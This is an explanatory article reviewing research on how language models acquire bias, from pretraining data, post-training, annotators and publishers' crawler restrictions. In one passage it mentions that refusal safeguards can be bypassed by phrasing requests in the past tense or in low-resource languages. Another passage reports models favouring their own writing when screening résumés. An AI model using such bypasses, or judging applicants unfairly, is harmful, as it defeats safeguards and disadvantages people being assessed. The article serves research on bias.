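Yahia and colleagues think bias appears early because stereotypes depend partly on which words occur together, and a model has to learn this before it can write fluently. They tested this explanation by counting words in samples of the text the models were trained on.

Their measure, pointwise mutual information or PMI, compares how often two words appear near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

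PMI(Italy, lazy) = log₂ [P(Italy near lazy) / (P(Italy) × P(lazy))]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often two words appear near each other, here within 40 words, than they would by chance. For each pair of sentences, the difference in PMI is the stereotype's PMI minus the reversed version's. Suppose a collection contains "lazy" 2,000 times and "diligent" 1,000 times, and that 16 mentions of Italy have "lazy" nearby while 4 have "diligent" nearby. Relative to how common each word is, "lazy" appears near "Italy" twice as often as "diligent" (16/2,000 against 4/1,000). The difference in PMI is log₂ 2, or 1, so this collection leans towards the stereotype that Italians are lazy.

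They then checked whether the model leaned most towards the stereotype on the pairs with the largest differences in PMI, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. There was no such relationship in untrained models. By step 2,000 the relationship was statistically significant on both tests, in both OLMo 2 and Pythia, and in OLMo 2 it stayed fairly steady through post-training.

Counts of nearby words support the view that models learn stereotypes from their training text, but the measure is crude because it treats a paragraph that calls Italians lazy the same as one that ridicules the idea.

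### What happens when the data changes

Removing a source of text from a model's pretraining data can lower some bias scores and raise others. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Removing Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both tests, but it raised the race score on one test and lowered it on the other. Removing FLAN, a collection of written tasks and answers, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for stereotypes about physical appearance.

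These results may be less puzzling than they look, because the differences are small. The overall CrowS-Pairs score was 56.2% with Reddit and 56.3% without it, and each figure has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. There was only one model for each recipe, so chance in training could also explain some of the differences.

Yahia and colleagues measured the effect of chance with ten small Pythia models trained on the same data with different random seeds. The seed sets the model's starting weights and the order in which it reads the text. Overall bias scores on CrowS-Pairs ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, but scores for physical appearance ranged from 45.8% to 65.3%.

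CrowS-Pairs has only 72 pairs about people's appearance, so the 19-point spread between seeds amounts to 14 pairs. If ten models chose at random on every pair, their scores would typically spread over about 18 points. The result is therefore better evidence that the test is too small than that some seeds produce prejudiced models. It does show that a developer who tests one model on one category could easily be misled. Yahia and colleagues sensibly advise against choosing a seed in the hope of reducing bias.

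Filtering made a larger difference than removing a source. The studies of filters on C4 and GPT-3's data had measured only which pages were removed, whereas these models show how filtering can affect a model trained on what remains. A model trained on DCLM-Baseline, a collection of web pages, scored 59.2% on CrowS-Pairs. The score was 55.4% when the developers kept only the 10% of the collection that a classifier rated most educational, and 52.0% when they kept only 3%. That last drop is too large to be explained by the margins of error, and it exceeds the whole spread among the ten seeds. On StereoSet, though, the strictest filter lowered the score by only 2 points, which could be chance.

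A different quality filter raised the CrowS-Pairs stereotype score by 3.7 points on one collection and lowered it by 1.9 on another. The choice of pretraining text therefore probably affects stereotyping, but developers can't yet predict from a filter's purpose whether it will increase or reduce it.

### Whether post-training removes the bias

Post-training did not change the smallest OLMo 2 model's overall bias score, but the number of pairs favouring the stereotype rose by 11 for gender and fell by 19 for race.

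Yahia and colleagues also looked inside the models to see whether post-training had changed how they produce stereotypes. They ran each sentence through a model three times:

1. In the clean run, they recorded the model's internal values for each word at each layer.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the word that triggers the stereotype, such as "Italy", so that it had less influence on the result.
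3. In the restored run, they kept the noise but put back one of the recorded values.

If putting a value back also brings back the lean towards "lazy", that part of the model helps to produce the stereotype. They calculated how much of the lean returned:

share recovered = (restored lean − corrupted lean) / (clean lean − corrupted lean)

The lean is the average difference in log probability between a stereotyped sentence and its reversal. A result of 1 means that all of the lean returned, and 0 means that none of it did.

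They then swapped the recorded values between the versions of each model from before and after post-training, in both directions. The swapped values worked about as well as the model's own in OLMo 2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.2. The strength of the stereotypes changed somewhat, but not consistently. For professions, the lean grew by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, and shrank by 9% in Llama 3.2.

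Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because they observed the effects of ordinary post-training and did not test post-training designed to remove stereotypes. The long plateau in pretraining may instead have occurred because the model kept reading much the same mixture of text, in which case different text later on might have changed its associations.

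The tests also measure the probability a model assigns to a sentence, not how it answers a user. An assistant could assign a higher probability to the sentence about lazy Italians and still refuse to mark down an Italian job applicant. The researchers tried a third test, BBQ, which includes questions the text does not answer, such as whether a janitor or a scientist failed classes in high school. But the smaller models tended to choose the same answer letter whatever the question, even after post-training, so their low bias scores were weak evidence that they were unbiased. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, or internal numbers, and the results may not hold for much larger models.

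When models write freely, post-training has more visible effects. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia and Hoyle (2026) asked successive versions of Olmo 3 to write stories about invented people with a given job and education. When the request did not state the person's gender, each stage of post-training increased the odds that the model would make the person a woman. When the request did state it, post-training made the stories about men more varied. Stories about women gained less variety after the first stage, and their gain was no longer significant after the later ones.

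A correction made in post-training might also be fragile. Biderman and colleagues point to research on safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Further training on harmless examples can undo it, and users can sometimes get around it by phrasing a request in the past tense or in a language with little training data. Corrections for bias could fail in the same ways, though this evidence doesn't show that they do.

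### Political content at each stage

The political content of training data also differs between stages. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) took samples of about 145,000 to 474,000 English documents from six datasets, leaving out code and mathematics. Two language models classified each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

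| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning (%) | Right-leaning (%) | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3 pretraining | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.8 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3 late pretraining | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2 pretraining | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pythia pretraining | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.6 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3 post-training | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.3 |
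| Preferred and rejected answers | Olmo 3 post-training | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.5 |

Post-training data contained less political material than pretraining data, but that material was much more one-sided. The true imbalance may be larger than the table shows, because on news articles that people had already labelled, the classifier found 75% of the right-leaning ones but only 59% of the left-leaning ones.

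The researchers then compared the data with the models' opinions on eight issues, such as migration, welfare and the environment. They used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party, for example that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times, with different wordings and instructions. Its stance on an issue ran from −1 for consistent opposition to 1 for consistent support. They scored the training data by subtracting the number of documents opposing a policy from the number supporting it and dividing by the total, so 80 documents in favour and 20 against would give 0.6.

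Models' stances closely matched those in their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88. Olmo 3 already leaned the same way on the eight issues before post-training. The example answers used in post-training took a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining data on five of those issues.

Ceron and colleagues say that these correlations do not prove that the data caused the models' opinions. The four pretraining datasets had an average correlation of 0.96 with one another, so a model's opinions would match a dataset it was not trained on almost as well as its own training data. Each model's correlation with its data also rests on only eight issues, and Pythia's was not statistically significant.

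It's also hard to say how much post-training strengthened the opinions. A model that has only been through pretraining is bad at following instructions, so its answers are inconsistent and its opinions look weak. Some of the apparent change may come from the model learning to answer the question. Earlier experiments that Ceron and colleagues cite made models less left-leaning through deliberate further training, but only slightly.

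Whether any of this counts as bias depends on what someone objects to. Ceron and colleagues prefer the word "stance". They want developers to document what the data contains, but they do not argue that developers should balance left and right.

### Training on a model's own writing

As language models write more of the text on the web, later models will train on more of their output. Researchers already knew that repeatedly training models on their own output can make them worse, a problem known as model collapse. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) tested whether it also makes them more biased.

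The experiment began by training a small Qwen model on 27,752 short human-written biographies, with equal numbers from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, which became its training data for the next round, and this continued for five rounds. In one version, each new biography kept the first 30 tokens of a human one, and the model wrote the rest, about half of the text. In the other, the model was given three human-written examples and wrote the whole biography.

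After each round, the model read real biographies and chose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession, the researchers compared how often the model was right about men and about women, then combined the differences into a single gap. The table also gives the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, where guessing would score 25%.

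| Round | Gap, human openings | MMLU (%), human openings | Gap, whole text by model | MMLU (%), whole text by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human text only | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before other signs of decline appear. The first round supports this, especially in the version with human openings, where the gap widened while the exam score barely moved. But the gap in that version grew most in round 4, when the exam score had already fallen by 8 points. They also point out that the model kept getting better at predicting its training text, but this is weak evidence that the model had not declined, because the text came from the model itself and changed every round.

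In the other version, the gap widened for two rounds and then returned almost to where it began. By then the model was guessing on the exam, and its accuracy at identifying professions had fallen from 80% to 72%. The gap may have narrowed because the model had become worse at judging everyone, which would be little improvement.

The growing differences mostly followed existing stereotypes. For example, the model became relatively better at recognising female nurses and male professors. Another measure of gender bias doubled over the five rounds with human openings, but the model favoured the stereotype on a slightly smaller share of CrowS-Pairs sentences at the end than at the start.

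Restarting from an earlier version of the model in each round protected its general ability much better than continuing to train the same one. Its exam score was still 39% or 37% after five rounds, depending on how it wrote the biographies. The gap still grew, to 17.9 and 18.9, so restarting is only a partial remedy. These gaps varied between consecutive rounds, in one case from 14.2 to 18.3, so small differences between the methods should not count for much.

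Keeping enough human text in the training data can prevent or slow model collapse, according to earlier research that Proskurina and colleagues cite. It might also limit the growth of bias, but they did not test this by mixing complete human biographies back into the data. They also used a single small model and did not filter its output, which a company might do. Synthetic data may also pass on traits that no reader would notice in the text.

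### Models that favour their own writing

People increasingly use language models to judge text as well as write it. Employers use them to screen résumés, and many applicants use them to write résumés. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether applicants who happen to use the same model as the employer have an advantage.

The study used 2,245 real résumés that people had written before AI writing tools became common. For each one, a model wrote a new opening summary based on the rest of the résumé, about as long as a person would typically write. The same model then compared the original and new summaries, presented in random order, and chose the stronger one. Because both summaries described the same person, the candidate's qualifications could not explain the choice.

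The researchers defined self-preference as the difference between how often a model chose its own summary and how often it chose the human one. After they adjusted for length, tone, grammar and similarity to the rest of the résumé, the larger models' self-preference ranged from 67% to 82%. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the highest figure, which means it would choose its own summary about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

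The models' summaries may still have been better in ways that the adjustments missed. To check, Xu and colleagues had people compare some of the pairs without knowing who had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 tended to choose their own summaries even when the people thought the human-written one was better.

It's less clear that the models favour their own writing over that of other models. After the adjustments for quality, DeepSeek-V3 still favoured its own summaries over those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, by 12% and 15.5% respectively. But GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and Llama 3.3 showed little preference either way. When the adjustments used people's judgements of quality instead, none of the three significantly favoured its own writing over another model's. An applicant may therefore gain most of the advantage by using any good model, which would mainly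 disadvantage applicants who write their own summaries.

Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each time, five human-written summaries and AI versions of the same five competed for four interviews. The AI versions were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview, depending on the occupation, and their advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Real applicants would also differ in experience, so style would probably matter less.

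The researchers tried two countermeasures. In one, they told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the résumé and consider only its quality. In the other, they added two much smaller models and took a majority vote.

| Model | Self-preference before (%) | With the instruction (%) | With the vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| Llama 3.3 | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

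The vote looks better, but some of its success may come from adding noise. If the two small models had chosen at random, the vote would have cut each figure in half and also weakened any sound judgement by the large model. An employer would need to check that the panel still picks the better candidate, which this experiment couldn't show because both summaries in every pair described the same person.

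These models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. If the preference for AI prose persists, models could add more of it to their successors' training data. Models already help to choose pretraining text, as Llama 3 did for FineWeb-Edu, and they often judge the answers used in post-training. The résumé experiment did not test this effect on training data.

### An experiment to settle the question

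Following a model through training shows when a bias appears, but not whether changing the data would have prevented it. Biderman and colleagues describe an unsolved problem that would test this directly. A developer who wants an image generator to show women in each profession at the rate recorded in US labour statistics would need to know what share of the training pictures should show women.

Matching the two shares is not enough, because models can exaggerate an imbalance, as one did with the photographs of people cooking. Biderman and colleagues say that no current training method reliably produces the intended share.

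Researchers could look for a rule that links the share of women in training pictures to the share in generated pictures. They could train many small image generators that differ only in the share of women shown in each profession, with several random seeds for each share. If training pictures with 30%, 50% and 70% women led to generated pictures with 15%, 50% and 85% women, a developer who wanted 67% would need about 60% in the training pictures. The researchers could test the rule by predicting the training share needed for professions they had left out, and for a larger model before training it. If the predictions were right, developers could choose their data to produce the result they want.

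The researchers would pretrain a second group of generators on unadjusted pictures, then correct them in post-training until they drew women at the same rate as the first group. They would use the same annotators for both groups, in case the annotators' opinions also affect the results. They would then give both groups unfamiliar requests and train them further on unrelated pictures. If only the second group moved back towards its earlier imbalance, developers would have good reason to deal with bias in pretraining. If both groups kept drawing women at the same rate, correcting a model after pretraining would be enough, and much cheaper.

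The same design would work for text, with biographies instead of pictures. Small models make that kind of control feasible. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained one only on 37 novels by ten women, including Jane Austen and the Brontës, and found internal features that responded to gender and kinship. They knew every book in the training data but did not train a second model on altered versions of the novels, so they could not tell which passages had produced those features.

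## Whether the people who label data change what models learn

Much of post-training depends on people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare several answers to the same prompt or rate them one by one. Developers use this data to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would score an answer, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model on the annotators' choices without a separate reward model.

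Annotators with different backgrounds and beliefs may prefer different answers. Their instructions may also specify which answers to prefer, and their working conditions may make their labels unreliable. A developer could respond by recruiting different people, rewriting the instructions or changing how the work is organised, depending on which of these influences is strongest.

### Annotators' backgrounds and beliefs

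*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), an early study of software that detects offensive posts, examined collections of tweets that paid annotators had labelled. In one collection of about 25,000, tweets that resembled African American English were more likely to be labelled "offensive", with a correlation of 0.42. The researchers trained a classifier on these labels, and it flagged 46.3% of the tweets in African American English that annotators had not called offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English.

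The annotators may not be responsible for the whole link between dialect and offence. The collection's creators started from a list of hate-speech terms, and annotators labelled 77% of the resulting tweets "offensive". Gathering the tweets differently might have produced a weaker link.

A follow-up led by Sap, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), looked at which people find such posts offensive. In one part, 641 Americans rated 15 posts, and white and Black participants did not differ in how offensive they found posts in African American English. In another, 173 people rated nearly 600 posts, and conservative participants found the ones in African American English more offensive than other participants did. People who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs also rated anti-Black posts as less offensive. A company that recruited annotators by race alone might therefore change its labels very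 little.

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023) compared language models' answers to survey questions with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models that had only been pretrained were closest to moderate-to-conservative people with low incomes, while models trained on human feedback were closest to liberals with high incomes. The annotators' opinions could explain this difference, but so could the instructions developers gave them, and the comparison can't separate the two. The models tested are also now several years old.

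Newer datasets record who gave each rating. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. Annotators' traits, including their education, politics and moral values, explained only 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%. People who had experienced more abuse online gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Race had no significant effect on its own.

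People within a group also disagree with one another. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found that knowing which person gave a label usually helps predict the label more than knowing that person's demographic group.

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports larger differences. The researchers asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a language model's answers to prompts related to gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did. These percentages come from a regression on a five-point scale and probably describe odds, so the differences in the ratings would be smaller.

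### How much of the difference reaches the model

Ali and colleagues then trained models on one group's ratings at a time. They compared groups in pairs, using the same number of ratings from each group, and repeated the experiment with seven models. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' answers.

| Groups compared | What GPT-4o-mini scored | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
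| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | 3.5 lower |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | 4.9 higher |
| White people's ratings instead of Black people's | Emotional awareness | 4.6 higher |

The annotators' identity therefore affected the trained models, but only slightly. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings lowered toxicity by 24.2 points, about seven times the difference between using women's and men's ratings. The scores for emotional awareness also depend on how GPT-4o-mini assessed it. Its assessments matched those of human experts 85% of the time, but Black users might not agree that the model trained on Black people's ratings was less emotionally aware.

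Some preferences never reach the model because annotators have no chance to express them. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and compared their preferences with the answers of 21 language models. In every country, some people preferred answers that expressed traditional values and others preferred secular ones, but the models' English answers were nearly always secular. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, on average only 15% of the sets included at least one that expressed traditional values. An annotator who wants a religious reply to a message about bereavement can't choose one if all four replies are secular.

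Zhang and colleagues tested whether annotators' values change what models learn by replacing the annotators with GPT-4o, which always picked the answer closer to a chosen value. Models trained on its choices among ordinary answers hardly moved towards that value, beating the original model in only about half of comparisons. The researchers then told a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" and repeated the training. The new models beat the original in about 70% to 90% of comparisons.

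Recruiting a more varied group of annotators may therefore achieve little if the answers they see are all alike. Zhang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, used the more varied answers to build a public dataset called Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

Reward models can also misrepresent annotators' preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models that judge answers, using pairs of answers that differed in a feature such as length, jargon or vagueness. The models disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of evaluations. A trained model can therefore learn to write in a way that most annotators would have rejected.

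*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found signs of bias against African American English in reward models, but it is unclear whether annotators caused it. The study tested 17 models on prompts and answers before and after software translated them into the dialect. On average, the models were 4 percentage points worse at predicting the preferred answer in the translated versions, and all 17 gave the translated answers lower scores. But on pairs of texts written by people, nine models significantly favoured African American English and six favoured white mainstream English. Some of the bias in the first test may therefore be a reaction to unnatural translations. Mire and colleagues could not trace the bias to annotators because few preference datasets include information about who they were.

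### What annotators are told to do

Sap and colleagues also tested the effect of instructions by having three separate groups of workers rate the same 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweets, another was also told the dialect of each tweet, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. The first group said that 42.5% of the tweets in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1% in the second group and 30.1% in the third. Workers asked to consider race were also less likely to say that a tweet offended them personally (18.0%, compared with 26.9%).

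A few extra sentences therefore changed the labels by about 10 percentage points without changing recruitment. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. The researchers did not train a classifier on the new labels, so the effect on a model is unknown.

Chatbot developers give annotators much more guidance. In OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the researchers acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study" (quoted in Coyne, 2026, *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*). They wrote the labelling instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. They generally rejected applicants whose judgements agreed with their own less than 75% of the time.

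This kind of selection makes it hard to separate the effect of who the annotators are from the effect of their instructions. If a developer hires only annotators who already agree with it, their sincere opinions will match the developer's, whatever their backgrounds.

Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can have:

- **Extension:** Annotators apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. The designers should hire people who agree with them, and can overrule any answer they think is wrong.
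- **Evidence:** Annotators help the designers find something out. If it is a fact, such as whether an answer is true, the designers need people with relevant knowledge. If it is what a community finds offensive, they need a representative sample or people who know the community well.
- **Authority:** Annotators have a right to decide because they represent the public, much as a jury does. The designers should choose them at random and accept decisions they dislike.

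Whether an unrepresentative group of annotators is a problem depends on their role. If OpenAI wanted annotators to apply its researchers' preferences to more examples, a group that resembled the researchers was suitable, and critics should object to those preferences rather than to the choice of annotators. But a company that wants to know what the public finds offensive would skew its evidence by rejecting annotators who disagree with its staff.

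Coyne argues that developers often mix these roles. OpenAI told its annotators to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose idea of harm to use. If one annotator guessed what OpenAI wanted while another gave a personal opinion, OpenAI could learn little about either from their disagreement. Anthropic's researchers, also in 2022, mostly let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. They did not select workers by agreement, but they discussed hard cases with them, which could have influenced the workers' judgements.

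Coyne also warns that a company might claim its annotators speak for the public while still controlling their answers. The public could then blame the annotators for the company's decisions. Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role separately for each question. A company could ask doctors whether medical advice is correct and a random sample of the public whether a joke is offensive.

### Whether annotators give reliable answers

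Annotators are under pressure to work quickly and cheaply, which could make their answers less reliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for people who contradicted themselves in PluriHarms and in PRISM, an older preference dataset. One PRISM annotator rated the same exchange, a greeting and a polite reply, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

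In PluriHarms, people's ratings of prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. This figure comes from only three pairs of prompts, and one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined how inconsistent annotators affect a majority vote. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each PluriHarms prompt and counted the prompt as harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. They report that filtering out the less consistent annotators reversed the verdict on 18.6% of prompts, but the effect seems to be 11.3%. In their appendix, using only the more consistent half of annotators changed 17 of 150 verdicts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed 11 (7.3%). The 18.6% figure appears to add the results of these two separate tests.

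Their measure of inconsistency is also questionable. It compares how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they vary within random sets of prompts. An annotator who distinguishes mild prompts about self-harm from severe ones could look inconsistent, while one who rates them all at 90 would look consistent. This may help explain why the "consistent" annotators gave ratings about 13 points higher on average.

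Annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a company could not easily avoid it by recruiting from different groups. The study did not compare different levels of pay, speed or tiredness, so it can't show whether working conditions were responsible. It also did not test whether a model trained on the filtered ratings would behave differently.

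Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, explain how working conditions could create a bias. If tired annotators make random mistakes, the mistakes mostly cancel out in a large dataset. But stressful work could push many annotators in the same direction, for example towards more soothing answers. Suppose annotators choose the soothing answer 50% of the time when they feel well and 70% of the time under strain. If they are under strain for 40% of their work, they will choose it 58% of the time overall:

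0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.58

Hiring more people under the same conditions would only measure the 58% more precisely. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose ways to test for this kind of bias but have not yet collected data, so the bias remains a hypothesis.

### How a majority vote can erase a minority's view

Even when annotators answer reliably, a developer who combines their answers by majority vote can lose the minority's views. Suppose ten annotators each read the same 100 jokes. Three of the annotators belong to a group that 40 of the jokes mock, and they mark all 40 as insulting. The other seven mark none, so after the vote no joke in the final dataset is labeled insulting.

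Suppose instead that the annotators are careless and each marks 12 jokes at random. There are still 120 marks, and a majority vote will almost certainly label every joke harmless again, so the developer would get the same labels as from a consistent minority.

Keeping the share of annotators who object to each joke would preserve the difference. In the first case, 40 jokes would have a share of 30% and the rest zero, so a model could learn what the 40 have in common. In the second case, the objections would be scattered across the jokes and there would be no pattern to learn.

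Ali and colleagues tested several ways of combining toxicity ratings. The table shows how much each one reduced toxicity compared with a model that had no further training.

| Ratings used for training | Fall in toxicity (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Every rating | 24.2 |
| Average rating for each answer | 22.9 |
| Majority rating | 15.8 |
| One person's rating | 14.6 |
| Only answers on which everyone agreed | 3.9 |

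Using every rating may have worked well partly because about three people rated each answer, which supplied more training examples. But averaging did almost as well with one rating per answer, so the quantity of data is probably not the whole explanation. The poor result for unanimous ratings is less surprising, because annotators disagreed about roughly 85% of the answers, which would have left little to train on. The experiment measured overall toxicity and did not test whether the models had learned the views of any minority.

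Another remedy is to model each annotator separately. Coyne describes "jury learning", a 2022 method that predicts how individual annotators would respond and lets a developer choose which groups sit on a simulated jury. Li and colleagues found that safety models predicted individual annotators' ratings significantly better when adapted to each annotator, though they still made many errors.

These methods preserve disagreement, but someone still has to decide what to do about it. A filter must either block a joke or allow it, so someone has to choose how many objections are enough to block it. Coyne points out that a majority vote can be reasonable when annotators are judging a matter of fact, or when they have real authority and the minority will win some other votes, but it is a poor way to record what a divided community thinks.

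Modelling disagreement in labels can also preserve annotators' mistakes. One annotator rated the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, which probably doesn't reflect real changes of opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some questions to find unstable answers before deciding how to combine the ratings.

Replacing annotators with a language model would not avoid the problem. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that a model's agreement with human annotators depends much more on how disputed an item is than on the annotators' demographic groups. The model is least reliable as a substitute for annotators on the questions people disagree about most.

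### Which influence is largest

The results can't be ranked because they measure different things. Changing the annotators' group moved the trained models' scores by 3.5 to 4.9 points. Changing the instructions moved labels by about 10 points, but nobody trained a model on those labels. The research on inconsistency measured changes in verdicts and did not vary working conditions.

One experiment could compare the effects of raters' politics, company guidelines and working conditions. Researchers could recruit liberals and conservatives, and randomly assign half of each group to follow a company's guidelines and half to use their own judgement. Within each of these four groups, half would work short sessions and half would work long shifts with speed targets. Everyone would rate the same set of answers, which would need to express different values. Some answers would appear twice to measure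 reliability.

The researchers would then train copies of one model on equal numbers of ratings from each of the eight groups, using several random seeds. People from both political groups would judge the results, in case a single AI judge favoured one side. If the guidelines changed the models' behaviour by 12 points, politics by 4 and long shifts by 1, developers and their critics should pay most attention to the guidelines. The experiment could also show whether the influences depend on one another. For example, liberals and conservatives might produce different models when they used their own judgement but nearly identical ones when they followed the guidelines. In that case, recruiting a more diverse workforce would change little until the company also changed its instructions.

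## Whether publishers and governments change what models say

Annotators influence a model late in its training, but publishers and governments could influence it earlier, because they produce much of the text that models learn from or decide whether anyone may copy that text.

Publishers and governments could also influence a model's answers after training. Many chatbots now use retrieval, which means they search the web when a user asks a question and base the answer on the pages they find. If a newspaper blocks an AI company, the company's chatbot may soon stop citing it, but a model already trained on the newspaper's articles will still have learned from them.

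### How a website turns crawlers away

AI companies collect web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy what they find. Website owners can post a file called robots.txt that names a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and lists the parts of the site it should not visit.

Crawlers can ignore a website's restrictions, but *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two studies in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta obeyed them. The crawler of Common Crawl, a non-profit whose public archive supplies much of the web text in training datasets, also obeyed them.

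Website owners can block crawlers for training and retrieval separately. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data and another crawler, ChatGPT-User, to fetch pages to answer users' questions. In late summer 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited websites fully blocked GPTBot, while 6.5% blocked ChatGPT-User. But if OpenAI trains on users' conversations, pages that ChatGPT-User fetched could still end up in the training data.

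### Who blocks AI companies

Newspapers earn money from advertising, subscriptions and the sale of their articles. People have less reason to visit a newspaper's site if they can learn what an article says from a chatbot, and a company has less reason to buy a licence if it can copy the whole archive for free. A sponsor of propaganda, however, has already paid for the text and wants as many people as possible to absorb it, so the sponsor benefits when a chatbot repeats it.

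Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement of these restrictions in *Consent in Crisis*. They used archived robots.txt files to track the rules of 14,000 websites, whose text appears in three open training datasets, including C4, from 2016 to April 2024. In mid-2023, about 1% of the datasets' text came from sites that fully barred at least one AI organisation's crawler. By April 2024 the share was 5–7%. Among the largest sources it was 20–33%, and among the news sites in that group it was nearly 45%, up from 3% a year earlier.

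Other companies could still copy some of this text, because a site counted as restricted if it barred any one organisation. Some owners probably meant to bar more. Sites that barred at least one other organisation also barred OpenAI 91.5% of the time, but Meta only 52.2% of the time. Owners of 4.5% of sites blocked crawler names that Anthropic says it does not use, but did not block its real crawler. Websites' terms of service were much stricter, and 45% of C4 came from sites whose terms restrict crawling. Most crawlers ignore these terms.

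Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2026), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation ones. In September 2023 the figures were 23% and 4.6%. Popularity doesn't seem to explain the gap, since 10 of the 14 most popular misinformation sites that the researchers could reach had no such ban.

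The reputable sites also reacted to news about AI companies. In June 2024 the press reported that the AI search company Perplexity was ignoring robots.txt. The next month, 26 reputable sites that had given its crawler partial access banned it completely.

The reason misinformation sites did so little is less clear. Their owners may want AI companies to copy their text, but Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues point out that they may also lack the awareness or technical skill to prevent it. Some sites refuse to send pages to a crawler regardless of their robots.txt file. When the researchers' program identified itself as Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 25.6% of misinformation sites and 24.8% of reputable sites refused it. This doesn't fit the idea that propagandists welcome every AI crawler, although some of the refusals may come from a hosting company's security settings.

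Blocking AI crawlers may also hurt commercial publishers' business. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, report that about 75% of the top news publishers blocked these crawlers from mid-2023. Visits to publishers that blocked them fell by about 7% within six weeks, relative to those that had not. Records of human browsing showed a similar fall, but with more uncertainty.

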